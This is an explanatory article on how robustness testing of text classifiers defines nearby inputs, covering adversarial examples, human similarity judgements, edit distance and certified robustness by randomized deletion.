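# Nearby Inputs in Natural Language: Distance and Neighbourhoods for Robustness Testing

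## Why does robustness testing need a notion of nearby inputs?

Robustness testing checks whether a system still answers correctly after its input changes in a way that should not matter. The tester takes an input that the system handles well, makes a small change to it (a perturbation), and runs the system again. The tester needs to define "small", because without knowing which inputs are close to the original, they cannot say which changes the system should ignore. Much of the theory comes from work on neural networks that classify images, and researchers have since applied it to systems that read and write text.

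For text, it is hard to say which inputs are close enough that a classifier should give them the same answer. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews "positive" or "negative", and correctly labels "The film was good" as positive. Changing one letter gives "The film was food", which has no sensible label. Adding one short word gives "The film was not good", which is negative. Replacing every word can give "An enjoyable thriller", the only one of the three new reviews that should clearly get the same label as the original.

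### Local robustness

The property under test has a short formal statement. A system *f* is locally robust at an input *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε.

Here *f*(*x*) is the system's answer to *x*, and *x*′ is any other input. Both *x* and *x*′ come from the input space, the set of all inputs the system can receive. The function *d* measures the distance between two inputs, and the radius ε is the largest distance the tester allows. The neighbourhood of *x* is the set of all inputs within ε of *x*. The property fails if even one *x*′ in the neighbourhood gets a different answer from *x*.

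Usually *d* is a metric, which means that for any inputs *a*, *b* and *c*:

- *d*(*a*, *b*) is never negative;
- *d*(*a*, *b*) is zero only when *a* and *b* are identical;
- *d*(*a*, *b*) = *d*(*b*, *a*), so the direction of measurement makes no difference;
- *d*(*a*, *c*) ≤ *d*(*a*, *b*) + *d*(*b*, *c*), the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

Some versions of the definition also require the answer to be correct. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of methods for proving properties of neural networks, requires every answer in the neighbourhood to equal the correct label *y*, not just the system's own answer to *x*. A classifier that labels every input "positive" satisfies the formula above at every input and every radius, but it fails the stricter version wherever the correct label is "negative".

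Both versions assume that every input in the neighbourhood has the same correct answer. A label-preserving change is one that leaves the correct answer the same, and whether a change qualifies depends on the task. Changing "The film was good" to "An enjoyable thriller" preserves the label if the question is whether the reviewer liked the film, but not if the question is whether the review names a genre. A contrast pair is two inputs that differ slightly but have different correct answers, such as "The film was good" and "The film was not good". If a neighbourhood contains both members of a contrast pair, a classifier that gets both right fails the test, and one that overlooks "not" can pass.

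### Testing everything is not an option

Testers need neighbourhoods because there are too many possible inputs to run them all. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, strings of 20 tokens, roughly the length of one sentence. A machine that ran a billion billion tests a second would need about 3 × 10⁷⁴ years to run them all.

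The assumed vocabulary is fairly small. *The African Language Tax* (2026), a comparison of how models split up text, gives about 100,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but about 200,000 for GPT-5. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an exact figure of 201,088, which raises the count to around 10¹⁰⁶, and *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists 262,144 for Google's Gemma 3. Most of these strings are gibberish, but even if only 1,000 tokens made sense at each position, 10⁶⁰ strings would remain. A prompt, meaning everything a language model receives before it answers (instructions, examples, documents, earlier conversation), can also be thousands of times longer than a sentence.

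A neighbourhood reduces the number of inputs to test. Replacing any one token in a 20-token string gives about two million alternatives, which is few enough for a computer to test, but the difficulty is justifying that choice of inputs.

The input space for images is no smaller than the one for text. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, with 256 brightness levels, is one of roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. So size alone does not explain why the definition of local robustness worked well for image researchers but gives language researchers so much trouble.

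### Why the definition worked for images

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Subtracting one image's list from another's gives the perturbation η, and the size of η is the distance between the images. Two common measures of size are the ℓ₂ norm, which is the straight-line length of η, and the ℓ∞ or max norm, which is the largest change to any single number. Pixel values vary continuously, or in steps too fine to matter in practice. Any list of values within the permitted range is an image, though it may be an odd one. People cannot see changes below some size.

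Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a classifier should not respond to a perturbation η if every element of η is smaller than the precision of the data. Digital images, for example, often use 8 bits per pixel and so discard everything below 1/255 of the brightness range. The class should therefore stay the same whenever the max norm of η is below some ε small enough for the camera or file format to discard. The perturbed image can then keep the original's label without anyone having to check it.

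Neural networks violate this badly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest perturbation that would push a correctly classified image into a chosen wrong class. They succeeded on every sample for every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich"; the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes them as pairs of pictures that look identical and lie a tiny distance apart.

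Goodfellow and his co-authors explained the failure using a linear model that multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total grows by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The max norm of the perturbation is ε however many inputs there are, but the perturbation's effect grows with *n*. An image has many thousands of pixels, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the total.

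The right radius depends on the task as well as on camera precision. On the handwritten digits, the same paper used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, because each pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the result. This judgement about the task was easy to make and check, which is a large part of why the pixel neighbourhood caught on.

### What text lacks

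Text is discrete, so no string lies halfway between "good" and "food", and most arrangements of letters are not text in any useful sense. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) observe in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that in language "all changes are perceptible" and that replacing one word can drastically alter a document's meaning. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of early attacks on text systems, that after some changes even a person can no longer give the correct answer.

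Text has many metrics, but it lacks one on which a small distance guarantees the same correct answer. Edit distance, which counts inserted, deleted and substituted characters, is a metric, and so is the useless function that puts any two different texts at distance 1. With images, a tester can shrink the radius ε until nobody could dispute that the correct answer stays the same, and the neighbourhood will still contain a vast number of inputs. With text, the smallest possible change is one character, which is enough to turn "good" into "food". At any smaller radius, the neighbourhood contains only the original sentence.

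One workaround is to measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens or sentences. Embeddings vary continuously, so a tester can change one by as little as desired. But the changed embedding will generally not correspond to any word, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and replacing every word with one whose embedding is close tends to produce sentences that look odd to a reader.

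A change to an image that is too small to see leaves the correct answer the same, but readers can see changes to text, so a tester has to check separately whether the correct answer still holds. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers about reviews in which their program had replaced words to fool a classifier. The volunteers' judgements of positive or negative matched the original label 92.3% of the time. They did notice the changes, rating the difference between the two versions at 2.23 on average, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Alzantot and colleagues interpret this as a small difference, although it is not far from the middle of the scale. But Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that word swaps often changed the meaning, and that researchers had no shared definition of a successful attack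 on text.

### Three jobs for one neighbourhood

Testers use neighbourhoods to carry labels over to new inputs, to limit what an attacker may do, and to extend evidence from tested inputs to untested ones. A neighbourhood that works well for one of these purposes can work badly for another.

Copying labels from nearby inputs saves human effort, because every test needs a correct answer and labelling by hand is slow and expensive. Goodfellow and his co-authors described their use of perturbed training images as replacing the human with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". A neighbourhood used this way has to leave out "The film was food" and "The film was not good", because copying "positive" onto either would be a mistake. Leaving out "An enjoyable thriller" as well only makes the test less thorough.

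When the purpose is to limit an attacker, the neighbourhood is part of a threat model, a statement of which inputs an attacker is able to use. The more dangerous mistake is then to leave out something a real attacker would try. Someone who wants to get a particular message past a filter can rewrite it completely, so a neighbourhood of one-letter changes would miss nearly all of what that person might send.

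Extending evidence from one input to its neighbours requires a link between distance and the system's behaviour, but that link need not involve meaning. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe the strongest form, a proof that the answer stays the same at every point within some distance. They define the maximal safe radius as the largest ε for which this holds. A proof out to distance γ shows that the radius is at least γ, while an adversarial example at distance γ′ shows that it is at most γ′. Testing a sample of neighbours gives much weaker evidence. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero against perturbations tailored to the network, which had about one-sixteenth of the spread. Testing with random noise alone would have made the network seem fairly robust.

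### Whether attackers stay nearby

An image's label usually still applied to the other images in its pixel neighbourhood, but it is unclear whether that neighbourhood ever described what a real attacker could do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed papers on defences against small perturbations and found that well over fifty assumed an attacker who is given a randomly drawn example and may change it by at most ε. Many of these papers cited security as their motivation.

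Gilmer and colleagues compared the rules with what attackers could plausibly do, and sorted the possibilities by how much they constrain the attacker. In the strictest case, people must be unable to tell the altered input from the original. A looser constraint lets the attacker change anything as long as the content survives, as when pirates crop a pay-per-view boxing match to evade a copyright detector and viewers tolerate the cropping. Other attackers only need an input that looks unsuspicious, or one that carries a payload such as spam or working malware. Some face no constraint at all, such as a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling real case that required an indistinguishable change. Spammers create their image attachments from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can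 knock it over without knowing anything about machine learning.

They also tested a leading defence for handwritten digits, which had held up against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit legible, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also caused an error, after a median of six tries. The background changes were so large that any radius wide enough to include them would also have included images of other digits, whose correct labels are different. Pixel distance also did not reliably measure how visible a change is, since shifting a whole picture by one pixel is hard to notice but large by any of the usual norms.

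Ian Goodfellow, himself a co-author of the paper, countered that research on small perturbations is useful basic science whatever real attackers do, and that an error which is easy to find and repeat matters more to security than its share of the input space suggests. The paper accepts that there may be good reasons unrelated to security for studying small perturbations. Its criticism therefore applies mainly to using neighbourhoods as limits on attackers, and only weakly to using them to carry labels over to nearby inputs.

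For language models the gap is wider. In *Position*, a paper on attacks against such models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe resistance to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, so a classifier that failed under such changes was known to be insecure. They see no equivalent test for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce harmful content its developers meant to block. Whether the label "positive" is correct depends on the review, so it makes sense to ask how far an altered review has moved from the original. A rule against harmful output is supposed to hold for every prompt, so there is no natural starting point from which to measure distance. Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker use any input. Rando and colleagues consider this a loss, because attacks and defences are harder to compare without an agreed bound.

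## Does similarity of meaning obey the rules of a distance?

Edit distance is a metric, but it ignores meaning. A tester would rather have a distance in meaning that puts "The film was good" close to "An enjoyable thriller" and far from "The film was not good". The obvious standard for such a distance is human judgement, so it matters whether people's similarity judgements behave like distances. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly with countries, animals and simple shapes rather than sentences.

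Similarity of meaning fails one requirement of a metric, that only identical items have distance zero, because two different sentences can mean the same thing. Mathematicians call a distance that allows this a pseudometric. The failure is harmless, since most results about metrics still hold if sentences with the same meaning count as a single point. The other requirements are more disputed.

### Symmetry

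The best-known attack on treating dissimilarity as distance is *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977). The psychologist Amos Tversky pointed out that "a is like b" has a subject and a referent, and that people care which is which. He asked 69 students which order they preferred for comparing each of 21 pairs of countries. For one pair, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three preferred the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order of each pair reversed between groups. The average rating was higher when the more prominent country came second.

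To explain this, Tversky described each object as a set of features. If *A* and *B* are the feature sets of objects *a* and *b*, his contrast model gives their similarity as

*S*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* − *B*) − β*f*(*B* − *A*).

The first term covers the features that *a* and *b* share, the second those that only *a* has, and the third those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how prominent a set of features is, and the weights θ, α and β can vary with the task. People attend more to the subject of a comparison, so α is usually larger than β.

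If each straight line counts as one feature, the letter F has three features, and E has the same three plus a bar at the bottom. With illustrative weights of θ = 1, α = 0.75 and β = 0.25, the similarity of F to E is 3 − 0 − 0.25 = 2.75, while the similarity of E to F is 3 − 0.75 − 0 = 2.25. Tversky found the same pattern in an experiment that showed 32 people pairs of letters for about a millisecond each. When one letter contained the other, people mistook the smaller for the larger 17.1% of the time if the larger was the standard for comparison, and made the opposite mistake 12.4% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a one-line review is more similar to a long review that contains it than the long review is to the one-line review.

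The asymmetry in ratings has proved hard to reproduce. Aguilar and Medin (1999) tried to extend the result in *Asymmetries of comparison* and failed to replicate it. In their first experiment, 84 students rated pairs of countries and animals on a nine-point scale and gave almost the same ratings in both directions (5.48 and 5.39 for countries presented without other kinds of item). A second experiment, with 261 students and 30 varied pairs, also found no reliable asymmetry. It appeared only when the same person rated both directions one after the other, and even then it was small, with averages of 4.22 and 3.97. Tversky himself thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many settings, and that seems about right for similarity ratings.

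### The triangle inequality

Tversky's example against the triangle inequality, adapted from William James, uses three countries. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The distance from Jamaica to Russia therefore seems longer than the distances from Jamaica to Cuba and from Cuba to Russia combined.

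He did not call this a refutation, because ratings have no natural zero. Suppose people rate the three dissimilarities as 2, 3 and 9. The detour totals 5, which is shorter than the direct route of 9, so the rule is broken. Adding 4 to every rating gives 6, 7 and 13. The detour and the direct route are then both 13, which the rule allows. The ratings don't determine which version is the true distance.

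To get a testable rule, Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, assumed that similarity falls off exponentially with distance, a standard assumption in psychology known as Shepard's law. Adding distances then corresponds to multiplying similarities, and the triangle inequality becomes

*s*(*a*, *c*) ≥ *s*(*a*, *b*) × *s*(*b*, *c*),

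with similarities running from 0 to 1. If *a* and *b* have similarity 0.8, and *b* and *c* have 0.7, then *a* and *c* must have at least 0.56.

The researchers collected ratings for 40 triplets, with about 190 usable participants for each. Random ratings would break the rule 25% of the time. For Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, 41.4% of participants broke it, and for razor, knife and fork, 59.4% did. The violation rate was statistically significantly above chance for 4 of the 19 country triplets and 10 of the 21 others. The researchers had picked triplets that seemed likely to break the rule, so these figures are weak evidence of how often it fails in general. Some violations still look real, although the country result weakened under a second analysis, which left out ratings that made a violation impossible, and a different curve linking similarity to distance would give a looser rule.

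### Similar in what respect?

Razor, knife and fork cause trouble because the basis of comparison changes. Razors and knives both cut, while knives and forks are both cutlery. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued more generally in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970; published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020) that we say almost nothing by calling two things similar until we specify how they are similar. At an airport, an onlooker might sort luggage by shape and colour, but the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers about its owner and destination.

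Counting shared properties does not solve the problem. If every set of things counts as a property, then in a world of *n* things any two of them share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, because each of the other *n* − 2 things can be in the set or out of it. Every pair is then equally similar, so somebody has to choose which properties matter. The contrast model needs that choice too, since it starts from a list of features. A later critique, *On the similarity of features*, objects that people identify features by judging similarity, so the list cannot be fixed independently of context.

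The same thing happens with text. Consider three reviews:

- "The film was bad."
- "The film was good."
- "Loved this hotel!!"

A program that sorts reviews by subject or by tone should group the first two together, and one that sorts by sentiment should group the last two. The first and third have little in common in any of these respects, so "The film was good", like Cuba, resembles two things that don't resemble each other.

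Defining distance for one fixed task removes the conflict. If the distance between two reviews is 0 when they have the same correct answer and 1 when they do not, it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. But a tester must already know the correct answers to calculate this distance, and one purpose of a neighbourhood was to avoid having to work them out.

Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, express the dependence on respects as a formula. They treat the overall similarity of sentences *s*₁ and *s*₂ as a weighted sum,

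Σ *w*ᵢ simᵢ(*s*₁, *s*₂), where the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1.

Each simᵢ is the similarity in one respect, and each rater supplies the weights without stating them. Two people can therefore agree on every simᵢ and still give different overall scores. A sentence about a windsurfer and one about a surfer score 5 out of 5 for what the person stands on, but 1 for what propels it.

### Repairing the geometry, or doing without it

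Defenders of geometric models replied by letting the distance depend on context. In Robert Nosofsky's Generalized Context Model, each dimension has a weight that reflects how much attention it gets. Suppose the dimensions are region and politics, with Jamaica at (0, 0), Cuba at (0, 1) and Russia at (1, 1). With equal weights of ½, the distances from Jamaica to Cuba and from Cuba to Russia are ½ each, and the distance from Jamaica to Russia is 1, so the triangle inequality holds. If people consider only region for the first pair and only politics for the second, both of those distances drop to 0 while the third is still 1. The triangle inequality then fails across the three comparisons, even though each one uses a geometric distance, because the weights change between them.

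Carol Krumhansl's repair keeps the ordinary distance and adds a term for how crowded the space is around each item:

*d*′(*a*, *b*) = *d*(*a*, *b*) + αδ(*a*) + βδ(*b*),

where δ is the local density. If α and β differ, so can the two directions of a comparison.

Yearsley and colleagues, who favour a rival model based on the mathematics of quantum theory, object that nobody has an independent way to predict Nosofsky's weights, so the model explains violations only after the fact. They object to the contrast model for the same reason. This matters less to a tester than to a psychologist, because the tester knows what the system is supposed to do before comparing any texts. For a sentiment classifier, sentiment should get a large weight and length almost none, but it is still hard to turn that into numbers for every possible sentence.

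A tester can also do without a metric and define the neighbourhood of *x* as every text whose similarity to *x* is at least some threshold *t*. This set is well defined even if similarity is asymmetric and breaks the triangle inequality. Programs often apply such a threshold to cosine similarity, which they compute from embeddings. The threshold is only as good as the scores, though, so it matters how consistently people can score sentences.

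### How people rate sentences

Researchers usually measure similarity of meaning on a scale from 0 to 5, in a task called semantic textual similarity. A 5 means two sentences are completely equivalent, and a 0 means they are completely dissimilar. At 4, only unimportant details differ, while at 3, something important differs or is missing. The boundary between 3 and 4 therefore depends on what is important, and the task has to determine that.

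Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, examined how much individual raters differ. When two sentences differed only in abbreviating "Supreme Court" to "SC", all 15 raters gave similarity scores between 4.5 and 5. For "Someone is grating a carrot" and "A woman is grating an orange food", the scores ran from 0.5 to 4.5. Their average was 2.4, so a threshold of 3 applied to the average would keep the second sentence out of the first one's neighbourhood, although six of the 15 raters' own scores would let it in.

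They also had four trained raters score almost 15,000 pairs of Chinese sentences. The correlation between raters averaged 0.74, but for about 40% of pairs the standard deviation of the scores was above half a point. The researchers had deliberately collected difficult pairs, so ordinary text might produce less disagreement. Still, many datasets include only the average score, so a tester cannot tell a pair that everyone rated 3 from one whose ratings differed but averaged 3.

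Part of the disagreement comes from people reading the question differently. Solomon, Cohn and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Crowd Sourcing for Semantic Similarity*, found that some raters treat sentences as either similar or not, with nothing in between. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of chatbot responses, first overall and then separately for meaning and form. The overall ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with meaning after allowing for form, and 0.33 with form after allowing for meaning, so a general question about similarity also picks up differences in how the texts are written.

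Annotators still disagree when asked for a comparison instead of a score. In the shared task *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), annotators judged which of two stories was more similar to a third and disagreed on 406 of 1,237 triples. The organisers had selected triples on which language models disagreed, so this too is a hard sample.

Stating the respect in which two sentences should be compared helps to some extent. Deshpande and colleagues collected nearly 19,000 examples in which a rater scores the similarity of two sentences under a stated condition, such as "the number of people". Three raters checked a sample of 100 and reached an agreement of 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) re-labelled 2,834 of the examples and changed 55% of the labels. Some of the original labels were mistakes.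 Other examples had conditions that made no sense, such as comparing the colour of two animals when one sentence gives no colour. They also introduced new labelling rules, so part of the 55% reflects new conventions rather than errors.

Raters can disagree even about whether two numbers of people are similar. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, note that one rater may call 2 and 3 similar because they are close, while another calls them dissimilar because they are unequal. Zhang et al. checked 300 of the original human ratings by hand and judged 23% of them inaccurate. A tester can decide whether 2 and 3 count as similar by looking at the task. A program that estimates crowd sizes might treat them as close, but one that checks whether a booking fits a table for two should not.

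### Which axioms a test relies on

A certificate is a proof that a system's answer stays the same throughout a neighbourhood. The distance only has to pick out a definite set of inputs that includes the original, and *d*(*x*, *x*) = 0 ensures that the original is included. If the distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, a tester can reuse the proof for nearby inputs, which would otherwise need proofs of their own. Suppose a certificate covers everything within distance 3 of *x*, and *y* is at distance 1 from *x*. Anything within 2 of *y* is then within 3 of *x*, so the same proof gives *y* a certificate of radius 2.

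Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored text closest to a new one, for instance to see whether anyone has tested something similar. A program that checks every stored text only has to rank the distances, so it needs neither symmetry nor the triangle inequality. Faster methods often rely on both. If the new text is at distance 10 from a landmark text, and a stored text is at distance 2 from that landmark, then the stored text is at least 8 from the new one. A program that has already found a neighbour at distance 5 can skip that stored text. If the distance breaks the triangle inequality, the program might skip the closest text.

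A paraphrase test runs the system on rewordings of an input and checks that the answers match. It treats different strings as equivalent, so it cannot use the rule that only identical items are at distance zero. Symmetry holds, because if *x*′ has the same correct answer as *x*, then *x* has the same correct answer as *x*′. The triangle inequality matters only if the tester accepts rewordings of rewordings based on a similarity score. Each step can then pass the threshold while the meaning drifts, so it is safer to compare every rewording directly with the original.

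## What does counting edits measure, and what can be proved with it?

Anyone who correctly counts the edits between two strings gets the same number, whereas people disagree when they rate how similar two sentences are. The count doesn't measure difference in meaning, but a limit on it defines an exact set of strings around each input, and researchers have proved that certain classifiers give the same answer for every string in such a set.

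### Hamming and Levenshtein distance

Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. "The film was good" and "The film was food" are at Hamming distance 1. The distance between "The film was good" and "The film was not good" is undefined because their lengths differ. Small edits that shift the text can also produce a large distance. If someone drops the first letter of "The film was good" and adds an exclamation mark at the end, the result differs from the original at 16 of 17 positions.

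Levenshtein distance, the usual meaning of edit distance, allows insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, so it puts that last pair at distance 2. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes it as a proper metric. The distance is never negative, and it is zero only when the two strings are identical. Any edit can be undone by a single edit (a deletion undoes an insertion, for example), so the distance is the same in both directions. Editing *a* into *b* and then *b* into *c* is one way to edit *a* into *c*, so the shortest way cannot take more edits, which gives the triangle inequality.

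*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that edit distance is not symmetric if an attacker can insert but not delete, or the reverse. With deletions alone, "The film was not good" can be changed to "The film was good" by removing one word, but the reverse change is impossible.

The distance also depends on whether the tester counts characters or words:

| New review | Character edits from "The film was good" | Word edits | Same sentiment? |
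|---|---|---|---|
| The film was food | 1 | 1 | unclear |
| The film was bad | 3 | 1 | no |
| The film was not good | 4 | 1 | no |
| An enjoyable thriller | 18 | 4 | yes |

For a sentiment classifier, this order is nearly backwards. The only review that has the same label as the original is the furthest away by either count, so any radius large enough to include it also includes both negative reviews.

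If a tester counts edits to the model's tokens instead, the distance between two identical texts could be greater than zero. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) points out that several token sequences can spell the same string.

### How many neighbours a text has

A string of 50 characters over an alphabet of 27 symbols, the lower-case letters and a space, has 50 × 26 = 1,300 neighbours that differ by one substitution. Inserting one character gives 1,327 different strings, and deleting one gives at most 50. A computer can easily check all of these neighbours at one edit, about 2,700 in total. At two edits there are about 3.5 million.

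Real alphabets include digits and punctuation, and real texts are often longer. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) counted up to 85,686 neighbours at one character edit for articles in AG-News, a collection of short news items in four topics. An earlier method that only replaced letters with ones on nearby keys had at most 722 neighbours to check on the same dataset.

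Restricting the edits in this way makes sense if the tester cares about typing mistakes. *Formalizing Robustness Against Character-Level Perturbations for Neural Network Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes such restrictions with three settings: the probability of choosing each position, the fraction of characters to change, and the permitted replacements for each character. It treats a deletion as replacement by an empty character, and an insertion as replacement of one character by two. If the fraction is 0.1, the program changes one character of "The film was good", because a tenth of 17 rounds down to 1. If it can only use adjacent keys, "good" can become "food" but not "wood". Ma and colleagues used this method to generate training data. It describes typing mistakes better than an edit count alone, but it still allows changes that make the label wrong.

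### Why a classifier cannot be invariant everywhere

Four strings, each one character edit from the last, lead from a good review to a bad one:

- The film was good
- The film was god
- The film was bod
- The film was bad

A classifier that is locally robust at every string, even at radius 1, gives each string the same answer as every string one edit away. Single edits link any two texts, because you can delete every character of one and then type in the other. The classifier must therefore give every string the same answer, so when two texts need different answers, it gets at least one wrong.

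This is also true of images, since enough tiny pixel changes will turn any picture into any other. Image researchers could still work with pixel changes because they only asked for invariance around real pictures, and real pictures of different things are far apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang and colleagues (2020) call classes *r*-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2*r* apart. They found that *r* was much larger in four image datasets than the perturbations researchers normally test, and they proved that *r*-separated classes always allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust out to *r*.

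For strings, where distances are whole numbers, the proof is short if the classes are at least 2*r* + 1 edits apart. The classifier gives every text the label of the nearest text whose correct label is known. If *x* is a positive review and *x*′ is within *r* edits of it, then by the triangle inequality every negative review is at least *r* + 1 edits from *x*′. The nearest labelled text is therefore positive, so the classifier labels *x*′ correctly.

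Sentiment does not meet this condition. "I would now recommend it" and "I would not recommend it" are one character apart, so a classifier that labels both correctly cannot be invariant at radius 1 around either. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word.

A particular dataset may still pass, because two long reviews by different people are rarely a few edits apart. Passing is of little use to the tester, though, since adding one contrast pair to the dataset would make it fail. Separation is more plausible for tasks that depend on the whole text, because turning an article about football into one about banking usually takes many edits. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction between sentiment, which can depend on a single adjective, and fake news detection, which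 typically relies on features spread across the text.

So it is better to measure how far invariance extends around each text than to require the same radius for all texts. The methods below compute a separate radius for each text, and that radius can be zero.

### Proof by random deletion

RS-Del, short for randomized deletion, produces certificates for edit distance by voting. It was designed for malware detection, where the input is a program and the edits change its bytes, and CERT-ED adapts it to text. RS-Del can be built around any classifier, called the base classifier, without access to its internals.

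1. Delete each word of the input independently with some fixed probability, the deletion rate.
2. Run the base classifier on what is left.
3. Repeat this many times and return the class with the most votes.
4. Use the vote share to calculate how many edits the result can survive.

The certificate applies to the voting system, but the base classifier may still be fragile on its own. The vote share is also estimated from a sample. In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues used 1,000 shortened copies to choose the answer and another 4,000 to estimate the share, and their certificates hold with 95% confidence.

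The last step works because random deletion often removes the very words that an attacker changed. Let *p* be the deletion rate and μ the winning class's share of the votes on *x*. Suppose *x*′ is the same text with *r* words substituted. With probability *p*ʳ, all *r* of those words disappear, and what remains of *x*′ then follows exactly the same distribution as what remains of *x*. In the worst case, every other copy of *x* voted for the winning class and every other copy of *x*′ votes against it. The share of votes on *x*′ is therefore at least

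μ − (1 − *p*ʳ).

Huang and colleagues proved that this bound also covers insertions and deletions, even though the method itself only ever deletes. They did so by comparing *x* and *x*′ through their longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order. If a class needs a share of ν to win, the certified radius is

*r*\* = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log *p*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With a vote share of 0.95, a threshold of 0.5 and a deletion rate of 0.9, this is log 0.55 / log 0.9 ≈ 5.67, so the radius is 5 edits. As a check, 0.9⁵ is about 0.590, which leaves a share of at least 0.540 after five edits. After six edits the bound falls to 0.481, and the proof no longer works.

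CERT-ED extends the method to more than two classes by also using the runner-up's share, μ′. At worst, *r* edits lower the winner's share by 1 − *p*ʳ and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, so the radius becomes

*r*\* = ⌊log((2 + μ′ − μ)/2) / log *p*⌋.

With shares of 0.7 and 0.1 and a deletion rate of 0.9, this gives 3 edits. The earlier formula with a threshold of 0.5 gives only 2, because it allows for one rival having all of the remaining 0.3.

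### How large the radii are

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. At a deletion rate of 0.9, the radius cannot exceed 6 edits, because log 0.5 / log 0.9 is about 6.6. A higher rate raises this ceiling but leaves less text for the base classifier. Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED on five datasets, using RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, as the base classifier. They counted edits in words. For each dataset, the table gives the best of the three deletion rates they tried. The ceilings are calculated from the formula.

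| Dataset and task | Average words | Accuracy without voting | Accuracy with voting | Deletion rate | Median radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, topic | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 80% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB, film review sentiment | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 90% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin, spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 90% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 90% | 6 | 6 |
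| SatNews, unreliable news | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 95% | 8 | 13 |

The spam and LUN medians are as high as the method allows, but film reviews of about the same length have a median of 2 and lose the most accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment is more sensitive to single words such as "not", as we would expect from the separation argument.

Malware detection suits the method better, because a program contains so many bytes that a deletion rate of 99.5% still leaves plenty to examine. At that rate, Huang and colleagues reported a median radius of 137 bytes on one dataset, with accuracy of 96.5% against 98.9% for the ordinary detector. Checking every file within 128 bytes would have taken more than 10³⁰⁸ runs.

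For short texts, a certificate can be valid even when the classifier is useless. At a deletion rate of 0.9, all four words of "The film was good" disappear about 66% of the time, so a 0.95 vote for "positive" is only possible if the base classifier labels an empty text positive. Every text of up to five words is within five word edits of this review, so the 5-edit certificate from the worked example would prove that the voting system also labels "The film was bad" positive. A large radius is useful only if every text within it has the same correct label.

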